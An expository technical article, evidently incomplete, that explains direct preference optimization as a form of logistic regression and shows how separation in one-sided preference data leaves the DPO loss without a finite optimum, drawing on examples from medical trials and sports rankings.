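# Separation in preference data and what logistic regression statistics teaches about it

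## What do logistic regression, the Bradley–Terry model and DPO have in common?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to preferences by training it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one that a judge (a person or another language model) preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning, and many developers of open models soon adopted it.

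DPO is mathematically a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for relating yes-or-no outcomes to other quantities. Logistic regression can fail in a well-studied way called separation, in which the predictors divide the labels so cleanly that no finite estimate fits best. What statisticians have learned about separation may therefore apply to preference data. The Bradley–Terry model, an almost century-old model of paired contests, connects DPO to logistic regression.

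### Logistic regression and maximum likelihood

Suppose twenty patients have the same illness. Ten take a drug, and eight of them recover. The other ten take nothing, and four recover. A logistic regression describes such outcomes through their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: zero for an even chance, positive for anything likelier, and without limit in either direction. The logistic function turns log-odds $t$ back into a probability:

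$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The regression then treats the log-odds as a sum, here an intercept $a$ plus a coefficient $b$ times a predictor $x$, which is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the rest:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x$$

The untreated patients recovered at odds of 4 to 6, so $a = \log(4/6) \approx -0.41$. The treated patients recovered at odds of 8 to 2, so $a + b = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. Subtracting gives $b = \log 6 \approx 1.79$, so in the fitted model, the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by six.

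These are the maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Write $t$ for the log-odds of the treated group. The logarithm of the probability of eight recoveries and two failures, in the order in which they occurred, is

$$8\log\sigma(t) + 2\log\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)$$

At $t = 0$ this comes to −6.93. It rises to a peak of −5.00 at $t = 1.39$ and falls to −6.49 by $t = 3$. Each recovery adds $1-\sigma(t)$ to the slope and each failure subtracts $\sigma(t)$, so the slope is zero, and the curve peaks, where $\sigma(t) = 0.8$. With several predictors there is usually no such formula, and a computer searches for the peak step by step. Machine-learning researchers flip the sign and minimize the result, which they call the logistic loss. For one observation whose outcome had log-odds $t$ under the model, the loss is $-\log\sigma(t)$.

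### The Bradley–Terry model as a regression

A contest between two items also has a yes-or-no outcome: the first one wins or it doesn't. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Fang, Han and colleagues also point out that the model is a logistic regression. The log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ are $s_i - s_j$, the difference between their scores. The scores are the regression coefficients, and the predictors are +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all others.

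| Comparison | Predictor for A | Predictor for B | Predictor for C | Log-odds that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 0 | $s_A - s_B$ |
| B against C | 0 | +1 | −1 | $s_B - s_C$ |
| A against C | +1 | 0 | −1 | $s_A - s_C$ |

There is no intercept. One would stand for an advantage of coming first in the listing, like that of a home team.

Suppose A has beaten B in six of eight contests and B has beaten C in three of five, while A and C have never met. Maximum likelihood gives $s_A - s_B = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $s_B - s_C = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Adding the two puts A ahead of C by 1.50, which corresponds to an 82% chance of beating C. Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so analysts fix the scores by convention, for instance by setting one of them to zero. DPO is possible because the same constant can be added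 to every score without changing the probabilities.

Because of this additivity, no set of scores can reproduce rock–paper–scissors, where each item beats one rival and loses to the other. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO has the same restriction, and that a larger network does not remove it.

When the items are responses from a language model, there are far too many to give each its own score. Developers instead train a neural network to compute a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Because all the comparisons share one function, it can also score responses that no judge has seen. The log-odds are no longer a weighted sum of predictors, so this is logistic regression in a looser sense, but the loss is the same and still depends on the difference between two scores.

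### Preference training in two stages

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) calls it canonical. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations, then fit a reward model to comparisons, and finally train the language model to score highly on that reward model.

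Fitting the reward model is a Bradley–Terry regression. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. The developers then freeze $r$ and train the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the language model considered as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

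averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the fixed model from which preference training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: draw responses from $\pi$ and average $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If the reference gives two possible responses 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$.

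The coefficient beta sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Developers cannot differentiate the objective directly because text consists of discrete tokens. Instead, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy.

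### Deriving the DPO loss

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and DPO starts from it. Writing the divergence as an average puts both terms under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

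This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution. The repair costs nothing, since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ and only shifts the objective by a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

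$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

As a recipe the formula is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

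$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels, just as the added 5 did among the scores of A, B and C. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Maximum likelihood then yields the DPO loss for one pair:

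$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

The paper proves that this substitution does not restrict which preferences or optimal policies can be represented, provided the reference gives every response a positive probability. Reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

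### The margins h and u, and the reference as an offset

The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response. The log-ratio margin $h$ compares the two responses of a pair before beta comes in:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

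In DPO, $h$ is the amount by which the log-odds of the preferred over the rejected response have risen since training began. The logit margin $u = \beta h$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and training moves these to −41 and −49. The log-odds have gone from −2 to +8, so $h = 10$. With beta = 0.1, $u = 1$, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, but the rejected response still has a 27% predicted chance of winning. Both responses, including the preferred one, have become less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. Lambert's *Direct Alignment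 Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes such joint declines as a core issue with DPO.

The second term of $h$ depends only on the reference policy, which training doesn't change, so it is constant for each pair. Statisticians call such a term an offset, a known quantity that enters the log-odds with a fixed coefficient instead of an estimated one. Programmers can compute it for the whole data set in advance and store it, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

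So the reference policy sets the zero point of the regression. At the start of training, $h = 0$ for every pair, and the predicted preference is 50% even where the reference strongly favours one response. A positive $h$ means that the odds have moved towards the preferred response, but as Wills and colleagues stress, that response may still be the less likely of the two. The loss has no separate KL term, and only beta and the offset remain from the original penalty.

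Each gradient step raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with a weight of $\beta\,(1-\sigma(u))$. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the same weight with which each recovered patient raised the drug estimate. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight essential. When they tried an older method on summarization that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight, it produced long strings of a single repeated word.

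Suppose ten judges compare the same two responses and eight choose the first. If the policy only has to fit this pair, the best logit margin is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, as it was for the treated patients. With beta = 0.1, the log-ratio margin is ten times that, 13.9, and the odds between the responses change by a factor of $4^{10}$, roughly a million. A smaller beta requires a larger change in the policy to fit the same judgments.

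### What DPO changes in practice

DPO merges the reward regression and the reinforcement learning into one fit. The two-stage method produces a reward model that can score fresh text, so the policy keeps getting feedback on what it currently writes. Basic DPO uses only the responses already in the data set. This restriction did no visible harm in the original experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Later comparisons that Lambert cites put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the model's own outputs.

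In 2026 the leading laboratories rely mostly on reinforcement learning and distillation, but DPO remains common in open models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family of models that uses it, and *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-centric models for which a frontier model judged more than 200,000 pairs. Some developers don't use a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, so the smaller model never wins in these pairs.

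In both the patient and judge examples, two outcomes in ten differed from the other eight, which kept the estimate finite. If the preferred response won all $n$ comparisons instead, with beta still at 0.1, the regression would have no finite estimate.

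## What is separation, and when does maximum likelihood fail?

Suppose all ten patients who took the drug in the earlier example had recovered, while the untreated group still had four recoveries in ten. With no failures in the treated group, its log-likelihood would be $10\log\sigma(t)$, which always increases with $t$. It equals −6.93 at $t=0$, −1.27 at $t=2$ and −0.0005 at $t=10$, and it approaches zero without reaching it. Because a larger $t$ always fits better, statisticians say that the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, or that it does not exist. Separation is their name for the pattern in the data that causes this.

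### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

Albert and Anderson (1984) sorted the possible data sets for a logistic regression into three classes. The definitions below follow Kosmidis and Firth (2020), *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. In these definitions, $x_i$ is the list of predictors for observation $i$, including a constant 1 for the intercept, and $\gamma$ is a list of weights, one per predictor and not all zero.

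- **Complete separation:** some $\gamma$ makes the weighted sum $\gamma\cdot x_i$ positive for every observation with outcome 1 and negative for every observation with outcome 0.
- **Quasi-complete separation:** no $\gamma$ manages that, but some $\gamma$ comes close, with sums of zero or more for every outcome 1 and zero or less for every outcome 0.
- **Overlap:** no such $\gamma$ exists.

Four patients who receive different doses of a drug are enough to show each class:

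| Class | Failed at dose | Recovered at dose | Separating sum | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | dose − 2.5 | approaches 0 |
| Quasi-complete separation | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | dose − 2 | approaches −1.39 |
| Overlap | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | none | peaks at −2.35, with slope 0.91 |

In the quasi-complete case, the two patients at dose 2 lie on the boundary. One recovered and one didn't, so no model can give both outcomes a probability above one half, and their contribution to the loss can't reach zero.

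Separation is also quasi-complete in the trial where all ten treated patients recovered. The drug indicator is 1 for those patients and 0 for the untreated ones, who lie on the boundary. The intercept keeps its finite estimate of −0.41, and only the drug coefficient is infinite.

A combination of predictors can separate the outcomes even when no single predictor does. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) gives an example with thirty observations, $x = 1, \ldots, 30$, where the outcome is 1 from 13 to 23 and 0 elsewhere. No cut-off on $x$ alone divides the outcomes, but the model also includes $x^2$, and the two terms together separate them: $-587 + 72x - 2x^2$ is positive for the observations from 13 to 23 and negative for all the others.

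### Why the likelihood keeps rising

The proof is short. Write $b$ for the full list of coefficients. Let $z_i = x_i$ where the outcome was 1 and $z_i = -x_i$ where it was 0. Since $1-\sigma(t) = \sigma(-t)$, the log-likelihood becomes

$$\ell(b) = \sum_i \log\sigma(z_i\cdot b)$$

and $\gamma$ separates the data when $z_i\cdot\gamma \ge 0$ for every $i$. At least one of these numbers must be strictly positive, because otherwise $\gamma$ would affect no prediction and the predictors would be redundant.

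Moving from any finite $b$ to $b + s\gamma$ changes the log-odds of each observed outcome from $z_i\cdot b$ to $z_i\cdot b + s\,(z_i\cdot\gamma)$. As $s$ grows, none of these log-odds falls and at least one rises. Since $\log\sigma$ is increasing, the log-likelihood rises too. This holds for every starting point, so no finite $b$ maximizes the likelihood.

Under overlap, every direction $\gamma$ has at least one observation with $z_i\cdot\gamma < 0$. Moving along $\gamma$ sends that observation's log-likelihood to minus infinity, and the other observations cannot offset this because their log-likelihoods never exceed zero. The total log-likelihood therefore eventually falls in every direction. Since it is also concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, it has a maximum at a finite point. Together, the two halves give Albert and Anderson's theorem that the maximum likelihood estimate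 is finite if and only if the data overlap.

Under complete separation, scaling up $\gamma$ drives the logistic loss to zero. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* points out that an analyst who needs only the direction of the coefficient vector could accept an infinite length, but then every separating direction is an equally good solution.

### Ford's condition for paired comparisons

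For the Bradley–Terry model, one can check for overlap by drawing a graph with a point for each item and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each recorded result. Ford (1957) proved that finite scores maximize the likelihood, and are unique up to an added constant, exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from every item to every other. This is still the standard condition in current theory, for instance in Han, Luo and Xu (2026), *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

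*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) derives Ford's condition from Albert and Anderson's. Here a separating direction is a set of scores, not all equal, in which no winner scores below an item it has beaten. If arrows lead from A to B and back again, each must score at least as much as the other, so their scores are equal. When this holds for every pair, all the scores are equal and no separating direction exists. If instead some item cannot reach another, that item and everything it can reach form a group that no arrow leaves, so its members have never beaten anyone outside. Raising all the outside scores by the same amount then never raises a loser relative to the item that beat it, so the likelihood does not fall.

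In the earlier example, A beat B in six of eight contests and B beat C in three of five. Both links have arrows in each direction, so all the scores are finite. If A had won all eight contests against B, no arrow would lead back to A and its score would be infinite. The gap between B and C would still be $\log 1.5$.

If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, the estimated gap between every pair of scores is infinite. If C beats A instead, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, but the results satisfy Ford's condition and the three estimated scores are equal. Finite estimates therefore require some inconsistency, because a perfectly consistent judge produces separation.

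Butler and Whelan also work out which probabilities remain estimable when the condition fails:

| Arrows lead | Fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$ |
|---|---|
| from $i$ to $j$ and back | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| only from $i$ to $j$ | 1 |
| only from $j$ to $i$ | 0 |
| neither way | arbitrary |

Data can also leave a probability arbitrary, which is a different problem from an infinite score. Suppose A and B have played only each other, and C and D have played only each other. Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B does not change the fitted probabilities for the contests that took place, so every value of the gap between A and C fits the data equally well. Statisticians say this gap is not identified. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data from such a design can rank items in different groups against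 each other. An unbeaten item, by contrast, has a definite but infinite estimate, and a single loss can make it finite.

The condition often fails in sport. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, reports that it failed in the 2007 and 2008 regular seasons of the National Football League. Each of the league's 32 teams meets only 13 others in a season, and in 2008 the Detroit Lions did not win a game.

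### A failed fit: Philadelphia's 17 losses

Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 262 National Basketball Association (NBA) games played before 3 December 2014. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games by then. Kosmidis and Firth set the San Antonio Spurs' score to zero and ran `glm`, the standard fitting function in the statistics program R, with its default settings. It returned a score of −19.24 for Philadelphia, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A separate check confirmed that Philadelphia's maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity and that all the other teams' estimates are finite.

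The figure of −19.24 depends on when the program stopped. For $n$ observations that all have the same outcome, the log-likelihood has slope $n(1-\sigma(t))$ and curvature $n\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$. The algorithm in `glm` moves by the slope divided by the curvature, which is $1/\sigma(t)$, or barely more than 1 once $t$ is large. So the estimate grows in magnitude by about one unit per step. By default, `glm` stops when a step changes the overall fit by less than about one part in a hundred million. The 17 defeats contribute less to the loss with each step, and their contribution soon becomes negligible next to the loss from the 245 games without Philadelphia, which no step can remove.

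R warns about fitted probabilities that are numerically 0 or 1, but only when one is within about $2\times10^{-15}$ of either limit. Philadelphia's fitted log-odds of beating San Antonio are −19.24, a probability of about $4\times10^{-9}$, which is far too large to trigger the warning. Other programs stop iterating at different points, so estimates from the same separated data can vary considerably between programs, as *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes.

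The standard error is more misleading than the estimate. A Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error, and a ratio near zero is read as a lack of evidence. Here the ratio is −0.02 and the p-value is 0.98. Taken at face value, this is no evidence that Philadelphia, which had lost all 17 of its games, is weaker than San Antonio, which had won 13 of 17. Yet if Philadelphia had an even chance in every game, the probability of losing all 17 would be 1 in 131,072.

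The test fails because software computes the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood: the flatter the curve, the larger the error. As $t$ grows, the curvature shrinks like $e^{-t}$, so the standard error grows like $e^{t/2}$ and soon outruns the estimate. For the ten treated patients who all recovered, the result depends on where the search stops:

| Stopping point $t$ | Log-likelihood | Standard error | Wald ratio |
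|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.27 | 0.98 | 2.05 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 3.88 | 1.29 |
| 10 | −0.00045 | 46.9 | 0.21 |
| 20 | −0.00000002 | 6,965 | 0.003 |

The evidence appears weaker as the fit improves, which statisticians call the Hauck–Donner effect. *Mean and median bias reduction* (Kosmidis, 2022) shows the most extreme case, in which two predictors completely determine the outcomes of 100 observations. R reports coefficients of 62.6 and 132.2, and a Wald ratio of 0.003 for each. Firth's correction, covered in a later section, gives finite estimates and standard errors for these data and for the NBA games.

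### Detecting separation

Large coefficients and huge standard errors are common symptoms of separation, but *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows that they are unreliable. Its example is a survey of 659 people about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited. A logistic regression ran for 15 steps and gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and no warning. When Rusch and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, the coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, which looks normal. R printed warnings during that fit, but it does not store them with the result.

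A direct check is better. At a finite maximum the slope of the log-likelihood is zero in every direction:

$$\sum_i \big(1-\sigma(z_i\cdot b)\big)\,z_i = 0$$

The factors in front of the $z_i$ are all positive, so if a finite estimate exists, some set of positive weights makes the weighted sum of the signed predictors zero. The converse also holds. In the overlapping example with four doses, weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1 give a sum of zero. No positive weights do so in the two separated examples.

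Without first fitting the regression, a computer can search for such weights by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) shows that one linear program settles the question for a broad family of models, including many with more than two outcome categories. For the Bradley–Terry model, we can follow the arrows instead of solving a linear program.

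Widely used software mostly relies on rougher checks, according to the review by Rusch and colleagues:

| Software | How it checks for separation |
|---|---|
| SAS | Assumes overlap if the fit converges within eight steps; afterwards looks for extreme fitted probabilities and large standard errors |
| SPSS | Looks for fitted probabilities above 0.99 and a singular curvature matrix |
| Stata | Uses an undocumented check; under quasi-complete separation, drops the predictors and observations responsible and continues |
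| R, `glm` | Warns about non-convergence or fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 |
| R, `detectseparation` | Solves a linear program |
| R, `divoRce` | Solves a linear program, in exact arithmetic if required |

Rusch and colleagues wrote `divoRce` themselves, though they also call `detectseparation` the most reliable of the earlier tools. Exact arithmetic helps because quasi-complete separation depends on some sums being exactly zero, and computers round most decimal fractions. Stata drops the predictor that causes the separation. The review advises against this because it removes one of the most informative variables from the model.

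### Would another link function help?

The function that turns a score into a probability need not be logistic. Statisticians call this choice the link. The probit link uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and the Cauchit link uses that of the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. Even with this slower approach, separated data do not give a finite maximum likelihood estimate.

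With two outcomes, replacing the logistic curve with a probit or Cauchit curve does not prevent maximum likelihood from failing under separation. The proof that the likelihood keeps rising used only the fact that $\sigma$ is increasing and never reaches 0 or 1, and those curves share both properties. Yan notes that the Thurstone model, the probit counterpart of Bradley–Terry, fails on the same data.

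Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) showed in *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* that the case of three or more outcomes is different. In their models, each category has a score, the link converts the scores into odds, and dividing the odds by their total gives probabilities. One baseline category, which they call the reference category, has a fixed score of zero. It is unrelated to the reference policy in DPO.

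Suppose that, along a separating direction, the score of the observed category grows as $2t$ and that of a rival as $t$. With the logit link, the rival's odds relative to the observed category are $e^{-t}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. With the Cauchit link, odds grow roughly in proportion to the score, so the ratio approaches one half and the probability of the observed category levels off at two thirds. Finite coefficients may then give a higher likelihood than infinite ones. In an example with eight completely separated observations, the Cauchit log-likelihood reaches −2.78 at a finite point and at most −3.25 at infinity, while the logit model has no finite estimate. Conversely, Sablica and colleagues construct overlapping data for which the likelihood under a heavy-tailed link has no maximum at finite coefficients.

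The drawback of this robustness is that in the full version of these models, where no score is fixed at zero, only the logit link makes the log-likelihood concave for every data set. With any other link, a search may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Changing the link also wouldn't help with preference pairs, because a label has only two possible values and a one-sided pair would still have no finite estimate.

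### When is an infinite estimate an error?

An infinite estimate correctly describes the sample. If all ten patients in a sample recovered, a recovery probability of 1 fits the data better than any other. Kosmidis sees "no ambiguity in reporting infinite estimates", and Rusch and colleagues regard separation as a problem for estimation and inference rather than a defect of the data or the model.

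The infinite estimate doesn't reflect the sample size, since it is the same after one recovery in one trial as after a thousand in a thousand. Geyer keeps the estimate and adds a one-sided confidence interval, which runs from the value at which the observed data would have had a 5% probability up to infinity. For $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the lower limit on the success probability $p$ is the solution of $p^n = 0.05$. The ten recoveries are therefore compatible with any recovery probability from 74% to 100%. The lower limit would be 84% with seventeen recoveries and 5% with one.

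The infinite estimate reflects the data collected so far and should not be read as a fact about future cases. Philadelphia won its next game and finished the season with 18 wins. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* names two main causes of separation: strong effects and little information in the data. Adding predictors can also create separation but can never remove it, which matters for models with many parameters. When information is scarce, a few more observations may end the separation. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, describe a study of bowel preparation before colonoscopy in which one of four laxatives had no failures among the first 4,132 patients in the study, but had one by the time the study reached 5,000. In a study of birds, none of the first 17 seed-eaters had intestinal parasites, but 2 of the eventual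 30 did.

Šinkovec and colleagues simulated researchers who keep collecting data until a counterexample removes the separation. In the worst setting, the researchers needed almost twelve times the original sample on average.

Sometimes even more data would not produce a counterexample. Few people would pay an annual fee for a lake they never visit, so the infinite coefficient in the Texas survey may be close to the truth. The Olmo 3 preference pairs are a clearer case because the larger model wrote every preferred response, so more pairs made the same way would never include a win for the smaller one. An infinite estimate of the larger model's advantage correctly reflects how the developers assigned the labels, but it does not measure how much better the preferred responses are.

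## Why does the DPO loss have no finite optimum on one-sided preferences?

Suppose that judges have compared two responses to one prompt $n$ times and preferred the same one every time. Beta is 0.1, and the policy can give this pair any log-ratio margin $h$, independently of all other pairs. The DPO loss on these comparisons is

$$L(h) = -n\log\sigma(\beta h) = n\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big)$$

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the ten treated patients who all recovered, with $u = \beta h$ in place of $t$. Its slope in $h$ is $-n\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta h))$, which is negative at every finite $h$. The loss therefore keeps falling as $h$ grows, approaching zero without reaching it.

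| Logit margin $u$ | Log-ratio margin $h$ | Loss per comparison | Change in the odds between the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | × 22,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | × 490 million |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | × $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | × $3\times10^{43}$ |

Adding comparisons with the same winner scales the loss and its slope, but the loss has a minimum only once at least one judgment dissents. If the preferred response wins $n-1$ of $n$ comparisons, the best logit margin is $\log(n-1)$, so $h$ is 22 after ten comparisons and 69 after a thousand. One proof in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the more general fact that a finite optimal reward exists if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

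### Why beta and the reference policy make no difference

The loss depends on beta and $h$ only through their product $u$. It falls as $u$ grows, so for any positive beta it keeps falling as $h$ grows, and changing beta only rescales $h$. A loss of 0.01 per comparison requires $u = 4.6$, which means $h = 46$ at beta = 0.1, $h = 4.6$ at beta = 1 and $h = 0.46$ at beta = 10. In each case, more training would still lower the loss.

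In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. They prove that the log-ratio margin of every pair in the data set then goes to infinity at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any positive beta. They write that beta can slow the optimizer down but "cannot alter the final destination".

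The reference policy only sets the zero point of $h$, so changing it doesn't create a finite optimum. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence doesn't create one either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) examines f-DPO, a family of losses that make this replacement. In every valid loss of this family, the term for the rejected response goes to minus infinity as its probability goes to zero. Driving that probability to zero therefore minimizes the loss for any reference policy, even if the preferred response's probability stays fixed at a small value.

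The preferred response can even lose probability, as it did in the earlier pair with reference log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one. If training lowers the policy's log-probabilities to −60 and −158, then $h = 100$ and the loss is 0.000045, although the preferred response is almost 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. Fisch and colleagues show that some optimal policies in their setting put nearly all their probability on responses that never appear in the training data.

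### Azar and colleagues' argument about the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reach the same result from the reinforcement-learning objective that DPO replaces. Suppose that people always prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model can give a preference probability of 1 only if the reward gap $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ is infinite. In the optimal policy derived earlier, the ratio between the two responses is

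$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi^*(y_w)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}\;e^{-(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta}$$

If the reward gap is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every value of the KL penalty coefficient beta, however large, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response.

The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it is bounded, so it cannot offset an infinite reward gap. A policy that puts all its probability on one response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ from the reference. If $y$ has a reference log-probability of −40, the divergence is 40, and at beta = 0.1 the penalty is only 4 units of reward.

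The penalty already loses much of its force when preferences are nearly certain. Suppose there are only two responses and the reference policy gives each 50%. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response the following probability:

| True preference | beta = 0.1 | beta = 1 | beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10^{-6}$ | 20% | 46.5% |
| 99% | $10^{-20}$ | 1% | 38.7% |
| 99.99% | $10^{-40}$ | 0.01% | 28.5% |
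| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures reward. On this scale, raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the reward gap, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

A separate reward model trained on the same labels has no finite optimum either. But Azar and colleagues expect RLHF to suffer less in practice, because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The policy trained on those rewards then stays closer to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, although developers can still stop training early.

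### How often small samples are unanimous

Few preferences are truly certain, but a small sample often makes them look certain. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefers the first response, $n$ independent judgments all agree with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$:

| Labels per pair | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 80% | $p$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 77% |
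| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 1% | 36% |

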